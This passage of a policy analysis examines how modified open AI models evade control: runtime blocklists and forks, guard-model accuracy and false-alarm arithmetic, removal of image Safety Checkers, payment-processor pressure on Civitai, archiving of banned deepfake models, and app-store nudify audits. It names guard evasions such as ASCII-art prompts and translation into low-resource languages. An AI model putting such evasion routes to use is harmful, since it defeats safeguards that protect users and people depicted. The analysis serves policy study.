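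The models might also run badly without anyone noticing. In March 2026 Gerganov explained why local models often perform poorly with coding agents. He described a fragile chain of components from different makers and warned that whatever a user sees is probably "still broken in some subtle way along that chain" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A fork with too few developers could load a new model and still get worse answers from it than the official version would.

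The history of ggml.ai also suggests that independence is hard to fund. The company had a popular product and well-known investors, yet it joined a larger company in less than three years. Both sides presented the move as a way to secure long-term support. Lee and colleagues think the early investment paid for a period of independence but didn't create an institution that could maintain the software indefinitely. They infer this from the type of investment and how the deal was done, but other motives may have mattered as much.

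Slow support could therefore hold back users who would easily get around a blocklist. But it has the same flaw as refusing a whole family, because a delay affects both the original model and its modified copies. It also doesn't affect the thousands of modified models that llama.cpp can already run. A determined group could shorten the delay by writing the code for one important family, which has typically taken only a handful of changes.

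Some proposals would further reduce what the maintainers could block. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring developers of large open models to supply tested code for running them on at least one type of hardware other than Nvidia's. They also want public funding for runtimes. Either measure would reduce dependence on Hugging Face's employees, as intended, and would also make it easier to keep a fork up to date.

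### Closed front ends and curated registries

LM Studio's developers have more control over their program than llama.cpp's maintainers have over theirs, because LM Studio's source code is closed. If the developers added a signature check, few users could remove it, but users could switch to another application. Only three of the 35 applications in llama.cpp's README are proprietary, and the same GGUF file will usually open in several of the others. Someone who switched would lose a familiar interface and perhaps some saved chats, but wouldn't need to download the model again.

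A closed front end could leave modified models out of its search results, show a warning before loading one, or suggest an ordinary model first. These measures would have the most influence on people who don't care much which model they use, since those who care most would be the first to switch to other software.

Anyone can fork Ollama's program, which has an MIT licence, but the company runs the registry and can decide which models to offer there. If Ollama dropped a model, people who wanted to keep offering it would have to host the files themselves and persuade users to look for them in a new place. That would take more money and effort than deleting a few lines of code that block a model in the program.

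The registry also serves people who don't use Ollama's program. llama.cpp's README lists a tool, ollama-dl, that downloads models from Ollama's library for use directly in llama.cpp. A filter in Ollama's program wouldn't affect these people, but removing a model from the library would.

### What the maintainers have said and what they stand to gain

llama.cpp's README contains no rule on modified models, and Lee and colleagues, who also examined the project's contribution guidelines and discussions, do not report one. The guidelines that they do describe are technical, such as a request that the first version of a contribution should normally support only ordinary processors. Ollama has at least tolerated some modified models, since its catalogue has included Dolphin.

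Hugging Face has commercial reasons to be cautious about blocking models in the runtime. It reportedly had about $70 million in annual recurring revenue by 2023, largely from customers paying for managed versions of its platform. Lee and colleagues argue that its main interest is to remain the place where people find, convert and deploy open models. A block in llama.cpp could push some users to a fork, and whoever maintained the fork could make another hub the default. Hugging Face would then lose some of the traffic that makes it valuable, and the modified models would still run.

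Pressure from a government or a large customer could change that calculation. Even then, Hugging Face would probably find it easier to delete models from its own site than to add a check to a program that others can rewrite.

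## Guard models and built-in filters under test

A guard model could stop a harmful request that a modified model would answer, whichever copy the user has. Whether it does so on a private computer depends on how accurate it is and who controls the surrounding program.

### From a score to a block

When the user sends a prompt, the program first passes it to the guard with a policy describing what counts as harmful. The guard returns a verdict or a score, and the program decides whether to send the prompt on to the main model. The program can check the main model's answer the same way before showing it.

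Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a recent example, a guard with 3 billion parameters released in August 2026. The program asks it a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The guard computes one number for "yes" and another for "no", and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If the numbers are 2 and 0, the score is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or about 0.88. A program that blocks text scoring above 0.5 would stop this text, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would let it through.

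Other guards differ mainly in how they get their policy. Meta's Llama Guard has a standard list of hazards. It labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that unsafe text violates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy the developer writes and reasons about it before giving a result. It has no default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) points out, so its test scores partly depend on how well the testers wrote the policy they used.

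None of these guards can block anything alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another guard, says that "the application decides the enforcement action". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* likewise leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. A company controls the application on its own server, but on a private computer the owner controls it and can choose a program that has no guard.

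### Detection and false alarms

In *BELLS-O* (2026), Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, none of whom sells a guard, compared 24 guards and general-purpose models on 1,400 prompts. These include 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, such as cyberattacks and self-harm, and 300 plainly harmless prompts. A second set has 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers, generated with the version of Dolphin that Venice.ai commissioned. The table gives averages over five runs for guards that can run on a good home computer.

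| Guard | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (strict) | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

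Size is a poor guide to quality here. The smallest guard, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, caught far more than Llama Guard 4, which is twenty times larger. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which its strict setting counts as harmful. It catches 92.7% of harmful prompts in that setting, but only 80.6% when the program lets controversial prompts through. Google's ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, but it flagged almost nothing. Google built it for a handful of harm types, which may explain part of its low score on a test with 11.

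The false-alarm figures are probably too low, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts. For *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues collected 600 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful at first sight. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of them, and the 1-billion-parameter version flagged 11.5%. The larger version also missed about a quarter of 5,761 harmful prompts. It was much better at recognising physical harm and sexual content than fraud, cybercrime and other nonviolent crimes.

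Detection rates also vary a lot between test sets. Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful answers in *RealGuard* (2026), compared with 82.3% in *BELLS-O*. It performed well below the small Qwen3Guard in both, so their ranking is more trustworthy than either percentage.

### Speed, memory and languages

A small guard model needs little computing power. Cruz Filho and colleagues trained several to imitate Llama Guard and timed them on a six-core desktop processor without a graphics chip. One with 66 million parameters took about 24 milliseconds per prompt, and one with 500 million took 128 milliseconds. Few people would notice either delay in a chat. But the smaller model wrongly flagged 10.3% of the tricky harmless prompts, compared with 3.8% for the larger one.

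Larger guard models are harder to run on home computers. On an ordinary processor they take seconds per request, according to Cruz Filho and colleagues. A graphics chip removes most of that delay, but memory remains a problem. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) measured 0.94 GB and 0.165 seconds per check for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and 4.89 GB and 0.173 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter version. At about 4.9 bits per weight, Llama Guard 4 would need some 7.4 GB on top of the chat model. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a 16 GB graphics card, according to its model card as quoted by TechInformed, but leaves little room for anything else.

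Guard models run even more slowly on phones. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a guard for AI agents that operate a phone's apps and shrank it to 4 bits per weight. Its median delay was 4.7 seconds on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a chip for high-end phones. That was slightly faster than sending the check to a commercial model in the cloud, but it would be tedious in a chat.

There is much less evidence on how guards perform in languages other than English. Cruz Filho and colleagues used harmless prompts written only in English and left Portuguese for later work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* includes a test in several languages, but the model acted as a chatbot in that test, and OpenAI says the test doesn't directly assess classification under a policy. Waibl and colleagues treat translation into languages such as Zulu as a way of attacking a guard, because models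 are less capable in languages with little training data. *CREST* (2025) aims to narrow the gap by training a guard on 13 well-resourced languages and relying on similarities between languages to cover 100. Until independent testers check such guards in each language, a 93% detection rate in English is weak evidence of how well a guard would work in Zulu.

Averages can hide other gaps too. OpenAI published unusually detailed results for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, which it runs on its own servers for vetted organisations. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people and 84.5% to 90.3% of those tagged with other racial groups. Makers of rival classifiers don't publish such figures, so nobody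 can tell whether theirs are better.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even when a guard is accurate, most of the prompts it blocks can be harmless, because ordinary users rarely send harmful ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard blocks 95% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the 2,093 blocked prompts, only 95, or about 4.5%, would be harmful.

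In general, if b is the share of prompts that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of blocks that are correct = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Raising the detection rate d to 100% would increase the share of blocks that are correct to only 4.8%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%, or one harmless prompt in 1,050.

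The published tests are too small to show whether any guard's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.095%. In *BELLS-O*, Qwen3Guard 8B flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 1.3%. At that rate, if 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of the prompts it blocked would be harmful. To rule out a rate above 0.095% with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,150 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and those prompts would have to resemble what people actually type.

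With a 2% false-alarm rate, a guard blocks someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a day about once a day. It would probably block a crime novelist or a security researcher more often. From the user's point of view, turning the guard off is reasonable if it has never caught anything they agree was harmful.

The best evidence on how people react to a lack of good performance data comes from professionals. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* warns that moderation teams in this position set thresholds incorrectly, lose confidence in their tools and in the worst cases abandon them. Home users have even less data, and nobody expects them to justify abandoning a tool. Many of them may well give up sooner, but no survey or usage log shows how many.

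More of the same guard's blocks are correct when people often ask for harmful things, about 84% if 1 prompt in 10 is harmful. Its blocks are therefore most often correct for the users with the most reason to turn it off. A higher share of harmful content may also explain the better results that companies have reported for OpenAI's image classifier. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at one company confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags, and at another company a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. Those figures come from OpenAI's early partners and concern online services with staff who can review a flag.

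A program can also make false alarms less annoying by showing a warning that the user can dismiss, or by sending flagged prompts to a second guard and blocking only those that both flag. If two guards with the accuracy in the example made errors independently, about 69% of the blocks would be correct, and detection would fall only from 95% to 90%. Real guards tend to misclassify the same prompts, so the gain would be smaller.

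### What happened to the Safety Checker

Image models provide some evidence of what happens to a guard once other people repackage the model. Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for image generation, includes an optional filter called the Safety Checker for Stable Diffusion and similar models. The filter examines the finished picture and withholds it if it appears to show forbidden content.

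In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied image models made for purposes that the hubs forbid. Of 1,141 full models, only 45 (3.9%) included the filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

The makers of the other 1,096 models may not have deliberately removed the filter. Many image models circulate as a single file of weights, which has no place for a separate filter, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many ordinary models include one. Their figures imply that about 230 of the 1,141 models were on Hugging Face, whose library supplies the filter. Even if all 45 models with the filter were among those 230, they would make up only about 20% of that group. The study examined what makers packaged with their models, so it doesn't measure how many users had a filter running.

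Still, the finding is strong evidence against relying on a guard to stay with a model. The person who downloads the model gets no filter, whether its maker removed the filter on purpose or used a format that left it out. Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs and companies that run models for customers apply filters on their own servers, where a model's maker can't remove them.

### Guards that come with the operating system

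Apple, Google and Microsoft supply language models with their operating systems, and the guards on those models are harder to avoid. An app sends a request to a part of the system that the vendor controls, instead of loading the weights itself. That part runs the model along with the vendor's checks and returns an answer or an error.

Vendors differ in how much they let developers adjust the built-in filters. When Apple opened its on-device model to other companies' apps in 2025, it applied guardrails to prompts and answers. Developers can choose a more permissive setting for apps that rework a user's text, for example by summarising it, but the model itself may still refuse. Microsoft's interface for Phi Silica, a small model on recent Windows PCs, lets developers adjust how much hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content the filter allows. On Android, a system service called AICore runs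 Google's Gemini Nano and handles its safety features outside the app.

An app's developer can therefore loosen some of these checks but can't swap in an altered copy of the vendor's model and keep using the same service. The checks cover only the vendor's own model. A user can run a modified model in llama.cpp on the same laptop, and the vendor's guard doesn't check what they type there. System models could indirectly reduce the use of modified ones if they are good enough that casual users don't look for alternatives.

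### Who benefits from a default guard

A default guard is most useful to people who weren't looking for a model without refusals, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot from GitHub about suicide without knowing that it runs on Dolphin. Curious casual users may also stop at a warning, although some will click through it.

Children benefit if an adult controls the settings. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies on teenagers' use for gpt-oss-safeguard, so that developers don't have to write their own (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). A determined teenager may still get around the guard by disguising a request. When Waibl and colleagues drew harmful prompts as pictures made of letters and symbols, 17 of the 19 systems they tested caught fewer than half. The teenager might also find it easier to install another program.

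Companies are in the best position to use a guard, because they often want one and can stop employees or customers from switching it off. They can also test it on their own traffic and adjust the threshold. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, advise companies to ask first how accurate a guard is on their own policy. As a warning, they cite the residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, who couldn't sign up for AOL in 1996 because a profanity filter flagged four letters in the town's name.

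## What happened when payment companies and hosts cut off model-sharing sites

A safeguard on a private computer works only while the owner leaves it on. A website is easier to pressure because it has bills to pay and depends on other companies to host its files and process its payments. The best-documented case is Civitai, the hub for image models, which lost the ability to accept card payments in May 2025.

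### Civitai before the cut-off

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models of real people that Civitai offered before it changed its rules. They found 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 imitated women. Some of the targets were not widely known, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

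*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a similar figure, with about 15% of Civitai's 221,304 adapters, or some 33,000, imitating a particular person. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both rely on the labels in Civitai's own data.

An adapter is a small add-on file that pushes a full image model towards a particular person, character or style. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves the model's weights W unchanged and stores two narrow tables, B and A, whose product the software adds to them:

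W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, together they contain 16,000, or 1.6% as many. Adapters are therefore quick to download and cheap to store in bulk. They are also easy to make. Some makers used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and according to one tutorial that Hawkins and colleagues found, the process takes 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

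Civitai already banned sexual images of real people, but it didn't explicitly ban models that could make them, as long as the sample pictures on the model's page were tame. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter, since they prohibited content published without the consent of the people it showed. Among 15,349 reasonably popular image models from the two hubs, Hawkins and colleagues classified 1,884 on Civitai and only 197 on Hugging Face as deepfake models.

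### From an ultimatum to two separate sites

According to Civitai (2025), the companies that processed its card payments told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments.

On 23 April Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped creators from earning money with real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) confirms that the site added several categories that month to meet payment processors' needs.

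Despite these concessions, Civitai warned in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its card processor was about to stop serving it. Users would no longer be able to start or renew memberships, or buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images. The processor stopped service on 22 May, a day early and without warning.

Civitai announced on the same date that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) describes the ban as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited new rules in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so payment pressure wasn't the only cause.

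In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models and generating pictures, came under the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site "temporarily" restricted pornographic material and depictions of celebrities, and that it switched off a feature that copied people's models from Civitai. In the announcement, quoted in 404 Media (2025), Tensor.Art said this feature had drawn it into the controversy over real people on Civitai, and it referred to "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations". Payment companies can therefore also put pressure on the sites users move to, if those sites take cards.

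Civitai had expected to accept cards again in June, but instead spent the summer trying gift cards and cryptocurrency. Card payments returned in October through the processor Stripe, but only on Civitai Green, a separate site without adult content. On the main site, users could no longer generate adult images with free credits, called Buzz, and had to use paid ones.

In April 2026 Civitai reorganised again. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* says that the company moved all mature material from civitai.com to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says that civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency, though Sogni competes with Civitai for customers.

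Both sites were still running in late November 2026 and adding features every week, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Civitai's changelog. Pressure from payment companies separated the sites' payments and storefronts, but they still share the same model files, reviews and download counts. A model can now have a different title, description and cover on each site.

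Some rules have loosened since the split. In September 2026, civitai.red dropped its ban on sexual content in a "mind-altered state", although it still prohibits drugs in sexual content and anything non-consensual.

### Fewer buyers, but nearly as many pictures

Civitai says that 29,500 users bought Buzz in April 2025 and 13,800 did in September. The loss of card payments probably explains much of the fall, since a business that loses its usual way of taking money will normally lose customers. Some users may also have stocked up earlier, because the site had urged them to buy Buzz or a year's membership before cards stopped working. Others may have left because of the new rules.

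*Beyond the Peak* (2025), a user's article on Civitai, reports that the number of images published there fell from 6.15 million in March 2025 to 5.50 million in June. This is weak evidence because the article doesn't explain how its author collected the data. The count also leaves out images that users kept private and can include images they generated at home.

| Monthly figure for Civitai | Before | After | Change |
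|---|---|---|---|
| Users buying Buzz | 29,500 (April 2025) | 13,800 (September 2025) | −53% |
| Images published | 6.15 million (March 2025) | 5.50 million (June 2025) | −11% |
| New models for forbidden purposes | 451 (April 2025) | 446 (May 2025) | −1% |

The number of buyers fell most, as one would expect if the cut-off mainly affected payments. But the three rows cover different periods, and only nine days of May followed the loss of card payments, so the last row can't show the effect of that loss. At most, that row measures the effect of the April rules.

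### How reliable the count of forbidden models is

The last row comes from Wang and colleagues, who searched eight hubs for image models made for forbidden purposes. From the rules of seven hubs (the eighth, CivArchive, publishes none), they listed 17 purposes that at least one hub restricts. They then searched for 99 related terms and found 42,906 candidates. They used GPT-5 to check each candidate's title, tags, description and sample pictures for whether it made images from text and what it was for. This left 23,947 models by the end of May 2026, counting each version and each hub's copy separately.

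Two experts checked a sample of 500 models and found that about 12% of the forbidden purposes GPT-5 had assigned were wrong. In one case, GPT-5 labeled a model as intended for political misinformation because its description warned people not to use it for political manipulation.

The list's breadth is a bigger problem for judging the effect of the payment companies' pressure. The most common purpose is sexualised posing, with 17,499 models, and Civitai's rules don't restrict it. The list also includes 9,065 models that imitate copyrighted characters or otherwise infringe intellectual property. Many models have several labels, but only 935 have the label for real people. The totals therefore mostly count models for adult art and fan art, and could stay flat even if the number of deepfake models fell sharply.

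The difference between the counts of deepfake models before the ban (over 34,000) and after it (935) also doesn't measure the ban's effect, because Hawkins and colleagues used a tag that covered almost all of Civitai's celebrity models, while Wang and colleagues found theirs with about ten search terms. GPT-5 also missed some names, particularly uncommon ones and those with digits in place of letters.

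The comparison of April with May has two further weaknesses. Models that Civitai deleted before the researchers collected their data are missing from both months. If the site had deleted more of April's models than May's, the real fall was larger than 1%. The study also has no control group, such as a similar hub that didn't change its rules. If people were making many more of these models everywhere that spring, a flat count on Civitai would suggest that the rules had some effect.

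### The day after the new rules

On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's new rules, a large number of its models appeared on CivArchive, a searchable index of image models that points to files on other sites. CivArchive began as a way to preserve models that Civitai and other hubs removed, and people can download from it without logging in.

Wang and colleagues don't give the number of forbidden-purpose models that appeared on CivArchive on April 24, but their other figures imply at least 577. CivArchive had 61.87% of the forbidden-purpose models that appeared across the eight hubs in April, so the other seven had 38.13%. Civitai, one of those seven, had 451, so the total for the month was at least 451 ÷ 0.3813, or about 1,183. CivArchive's share was therefore at least 732, and 78.91% of those arrived on the 24th.

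The timing is good evidence that somebody was reacting to the new rules, but weaker evidence for Wang and colleagues' interpretation that hundreds of makers decided to move. Every CivArchive entry in the study is a copy of a listing on another hub, so one person running a bulk import could have caused the whole spike. Models could also appear on CivArchive without leaving Civitai.

The study's best-known figure, that hubs had copied 40.76% of the models from one another, also depends heavily on CivArchive. Of the 9,760 listings labelled as copies, 8,318 are CivArchive's own entries. Without CivArchive, only 1,442 of the remaining 15,629 listings, or about 9%, are labelled as copies. One site therefore did most of the copying, and most hubs copy much less.

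Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that people could still get through CivArchive. These make up 12% of the study's CivArchive entries and 4% of all its models. Models can therefore remain available after a ban, but the study can't measure how often this happens because the researchers didn't start from a list of everything Civitai had removed. Their data would miss any model that disappeared from Civitai without being archived.

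The download figures don't reliably show where people went either. CivArchive's entries average 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. Multiplying each hub's average by its number of models gives CivArchive about 92% of all downloads in the study, although it has 35% of the listings and hosts no files. Its counts may include downloads from the original hubs or measure something else. The most popular model, with over 19 million downloads, is a CivArchive entry for a model on SeaArt, where models in the study average 172 downloads.

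### A second host as a new control point

CivArchive is an index that relies on others to store the files. It tells contributors to upload them mainly to Hugging Face, and 2,099 of its entries in the study link directly to a file there. Wang and colleagues traced these links to 3,820 files in 942 repositories, which belong to only 424 accounts. Many of the models that Civitai might remove therefore depend on Hugging Face, which could remove them too.

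Hugging Face would first have to find these repositories. It relies heavily on user reports, but 80% of the repositories have no description, and only 12% have its label for material that isn't suitable for all audiences. A list of links from CivArchive would solve this problem, since the links lead straight to the files.

Deleting the repositories would also remove a lot of other material. Two of them contain the same 9,982 files, and Wang and colleagues' keyword search identified only 365 of these, about 4%, as made for a forbidden purpose. The search will have missed some, but deleting the whole repository could still remove thousands of ordinary adapters. Deleting only one of the two would achieve very little, because the other would still have the same files.

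Hubs could instead compare individual files. Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share the hashes of models they have removed. Since October 2026, Civitai has made a similar check for a different reason, refusing any file that is already live under another creator's name. A simple hash check would be as easy to get around as a blocklist in llama.cpp, but it could still catch people who upload thousands of unaltered files at once.

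Some makers would welcome such a check, because they don't want others to copy their work. Four of them added long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models. The phrases make unauthorised copies easy to find and may lead moderators on heavily censored sites to remove the copies.

Civitai's ban on models of real people led to a more organised effort to preserve the banned models. Users on the chat service Discord began planning an archive in May 2025, when Civitai said that payment pressure would force it to change its rules. They sped up after Civitai announced the ban, because it gave the original uploaders only a short time before their models disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the users moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

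This is clear evidence of displacement, since few of Hugging Face's popular models in December 2024 were deepfake models. It is also evidence that most of the collection didn't move there. The 5,000 models equal about 15% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. People were adding around 2,400 more a month at the end of 2024, so by May the share was probably closer to 11%. The rest may have survived on other sites or on people's own computers, but they were no longer on a major searchable hub.

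Hugging Face had a rule against such models before anyone uploaded the archive. A year later it was still the main place where CivArchive's contributors stored their files, so Hugging Face hadn't stopped the archiving as a whole. Wang and colleagues did not trace the 5,000 models, and their data can't show how many of them Hugging Face removed.

Archivists can also avoid relying on a single host. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises an index of open models that people download from one another's computers. Its front page lists a modified Qwen model made with Heretic, the refusal-removal tool. Pirate Face says nobody can take the models down because the system has no single owner or point of failure. That is overstated, because a file is available only while somebody keeps sharing it, and obscure models may not have enough volunteers. But a company trying to remove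 a popular model from the network would have no central copy to delete.

### When a computing supplier or a developer withdraws

Civitai had lost another supplier before its dispute with the payment processors. OctoML, which provided computing for image generation on the site, ended the relationship after 404 Media reported that Civitai users were generating images that might count as child pornography. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML had first added a filter that stopped Civitai users from generating sexually explicit images. In the days before OctoML left, Civitai had also started blocking nude images of certain celebrities and automatically changing requests with mature themes so that the results wouldn't contain children.

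Those changes came before OctoML's withdrawal, so the withdrawal can't have caused them. Civitai found other ways to run its image generation service and continued to sell it. According to Wagner and Cetinic, adult material rose from 41% of the images that people posted on the site in January 2023 to 80% by the end of December 2024. Those figures include images made on home computers, which OctoML had no way to filter.

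Stability AI, which created the Stable Diffusion image models, changed its terms to prohibit people from using its models for sexually explicit images. Civitai responded in July 2025 by removing the company's core models from the site's own generator, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). The same terms may apply to someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home, but Stability AI can't see what that person generates.

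### What payment pressure reaches, and what it misses

Payment companies have the most influence over images that a site generates for its users, because the site has to pay for the computing used to make each one. If Civitai can't sell Buzz, it must pay for that computing some other way or generate fewer images. Downloads cost the site much less, since it only has to store and send a file.

Other companies also run these models for paying customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 of their forbidden-purpose models at one such provider, Runware, including 1,517 that matched CivArchive's entries. A user who can't pay Civitai could therefore switch to a provider that still takes cards, without downloading a model. Those providers would be as vulnerable as Civitai if payment companies targeted them. Neither of the two providers in the study discloses how much people use the models.

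The effect on people who make models depends on how they earn money. Civitai pays qualifying creators from a share of its previous month's revenue, so they earn less when the site does. But makers of deepfake models earned very little in tips. Hawkins and colleagues put the total for all 34,439 celebrity models at about 1.5 million Buzz, or $1,500, just over 4 cents per model. Few people can have made the models for that money, so losing it would give most makers little reason to stop.

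Others sell their work elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that 43% of the links to outside services in model descriptions led to sites where people pay for access, such as Patreon and Ko-fi. One network of 668 models on three hubs linked to a price list for new models and a record of 914 finished orders. Cutting off card payments to Civitai doesn't affect these sales. But Patreon and Ko-fi also take card payments, so payment companies could put pressure on them in the same way.

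Pressure from payment companies doesn't affect the free files people already have, because a downloaded adapter works without Buzz, a membership or a login. People had downloaded the celebrity models 14.9 million times before 2025, although one person may account for many of those downloads. Someone can also make a new adapter from a few pictures in minutes, so deleting the old ones mostly stops people who wouldn't go to that trouble.

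The pressure may also lead to sites that are harder to cut off. In October 2025 Civitai announced plans for deCivitai, software that would let any community run its own version of the site under its own rules. The company said the aim was to ensure that no payment processor or government could shut down creative AI. Payment companies would then face many small sites, some of which might not take payments at all. But each site would need someone to run it and pay its bills, and would probably attract fewer visitors than Civitai.

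### The objection from lawful adult work

Much of what the processors wanted Civitai to remove is lawful in many countries. According to the site, they demanded in January 2025 that it remove all adult content, and better moderation wouldn't have satisfied them. The demand therefore applied equally to an artist who drew sexual images of imaginary adults and to someone who made pornographic images of a classmate. The ban on depicting real people was also broad, because it covered even pictures suitable for children.

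Critics also accuse payment companies of applying their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work but Profits From Non Consensual Porn* points out that Stripe's policy excludes pornography and adult services, which bars sex workers whose work is legal and consensual. Yet Stripe did business with Civitai and Mage, two sites where people could make sexual images of others without their consent.

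Stripe's published policy excludes all adult businesses, even lawful ones, which partly explains why payment companies cut off model-sharing sites. Civitai says that even processors specialising in risky customers told it they were nervous about the open sharing of AI models, however good Civitai's safety measures were. Their concern is reasonable, because a processor can inspect what a site displays but can't see what people do with a model after downloading it. If the model is involved in a scandal, the processor may face legal trouble or bad publicity over a customer that brings in little revenue.

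The pressure also seems to have improved Civitai's moderation. The site says it can now put a new content rule into effect within hours instead of weeks, and that these controls persuaded Stripe to serve Civitai Green. Civitai has an interest in making its moderation look good, but Stripe did agree to take the payments.

None of this helps artists who make lawful adult content, whose work is now on a site that reportedly accepts only cryptocurrency. A narrower demand from payment companies would have spared most of them. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hubs ask for evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. A payment company could make that a condition of service without restricting drawings of imaginary adults, although somebody would still have to check the evidence for thousands of models.

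## Audits of app stores and search engines

Civitai survived the loss of card payments partly because people could still reach it through a browser. Phone apps depend more heavily on Apple and Google, because most people install them from the App Store or Google Play. Either company can reject an app or remove it from its store worldwide. The best evidence of how they use this power concerns "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image. The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit research group, audited both stores for such apps three times in 2026.

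### What the audits found

The Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" for its January report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. It tested dozens of the top results and dozens more apps from a list provided by the broadcaster CNBC. Using photos of women who don't exist, the researchers asked each app to undress a clothed woman or, if it was a face-swap app, to put her face on a naked body. They found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store that would show her naked or in very little clothing.

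The April audit, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, examined how people come across these apps. Using new accounts, the researchers typed seven search terms into each store and tested the first ten results for each term. The App Store returned 46 different apps, 18 of which could digitally undress someone, and Google Play returned 49, 20 of which could. In three of the App Store searches, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app. Following the stores' search suggestions led to more nudify apps, nine through Apple's and two through Google's. For example, when the researchers had typed only "AI NS", Apple suggested "image to video ai nsfw".

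In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) tested what a 13-year-old could download. The researchers set up two accounts in each store, one with parental controls, and used 14 search terms. They reached 135 different nudify apps across the four accounts.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers chose apps | Top results plus CNBC's list | Top 10 for 7 terms | Top 15 for 14 terms, on a teenager's accounts |
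| Found on the App Store | 47 | 18 | 61, or 24 with parental controls |
| Found on Google Play | 55 | 20 | 47, or 51 with parental controls |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removed by Apple | 28 | 15 | 25 |
| Removed by Google | 31 | 7 | 6 |

The October counts for each account, reported in EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026), suggest that parental controls cut the number of available apps by about 60% on Apple's store but did not reduce it on Google's. Both companies base age ratings on developers' answers about their own apps, so a false answer gets an app past the controls. But the researchers also approved each download from a linked parent's account, which a real parent might have refused.

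### Why the totals differ so much

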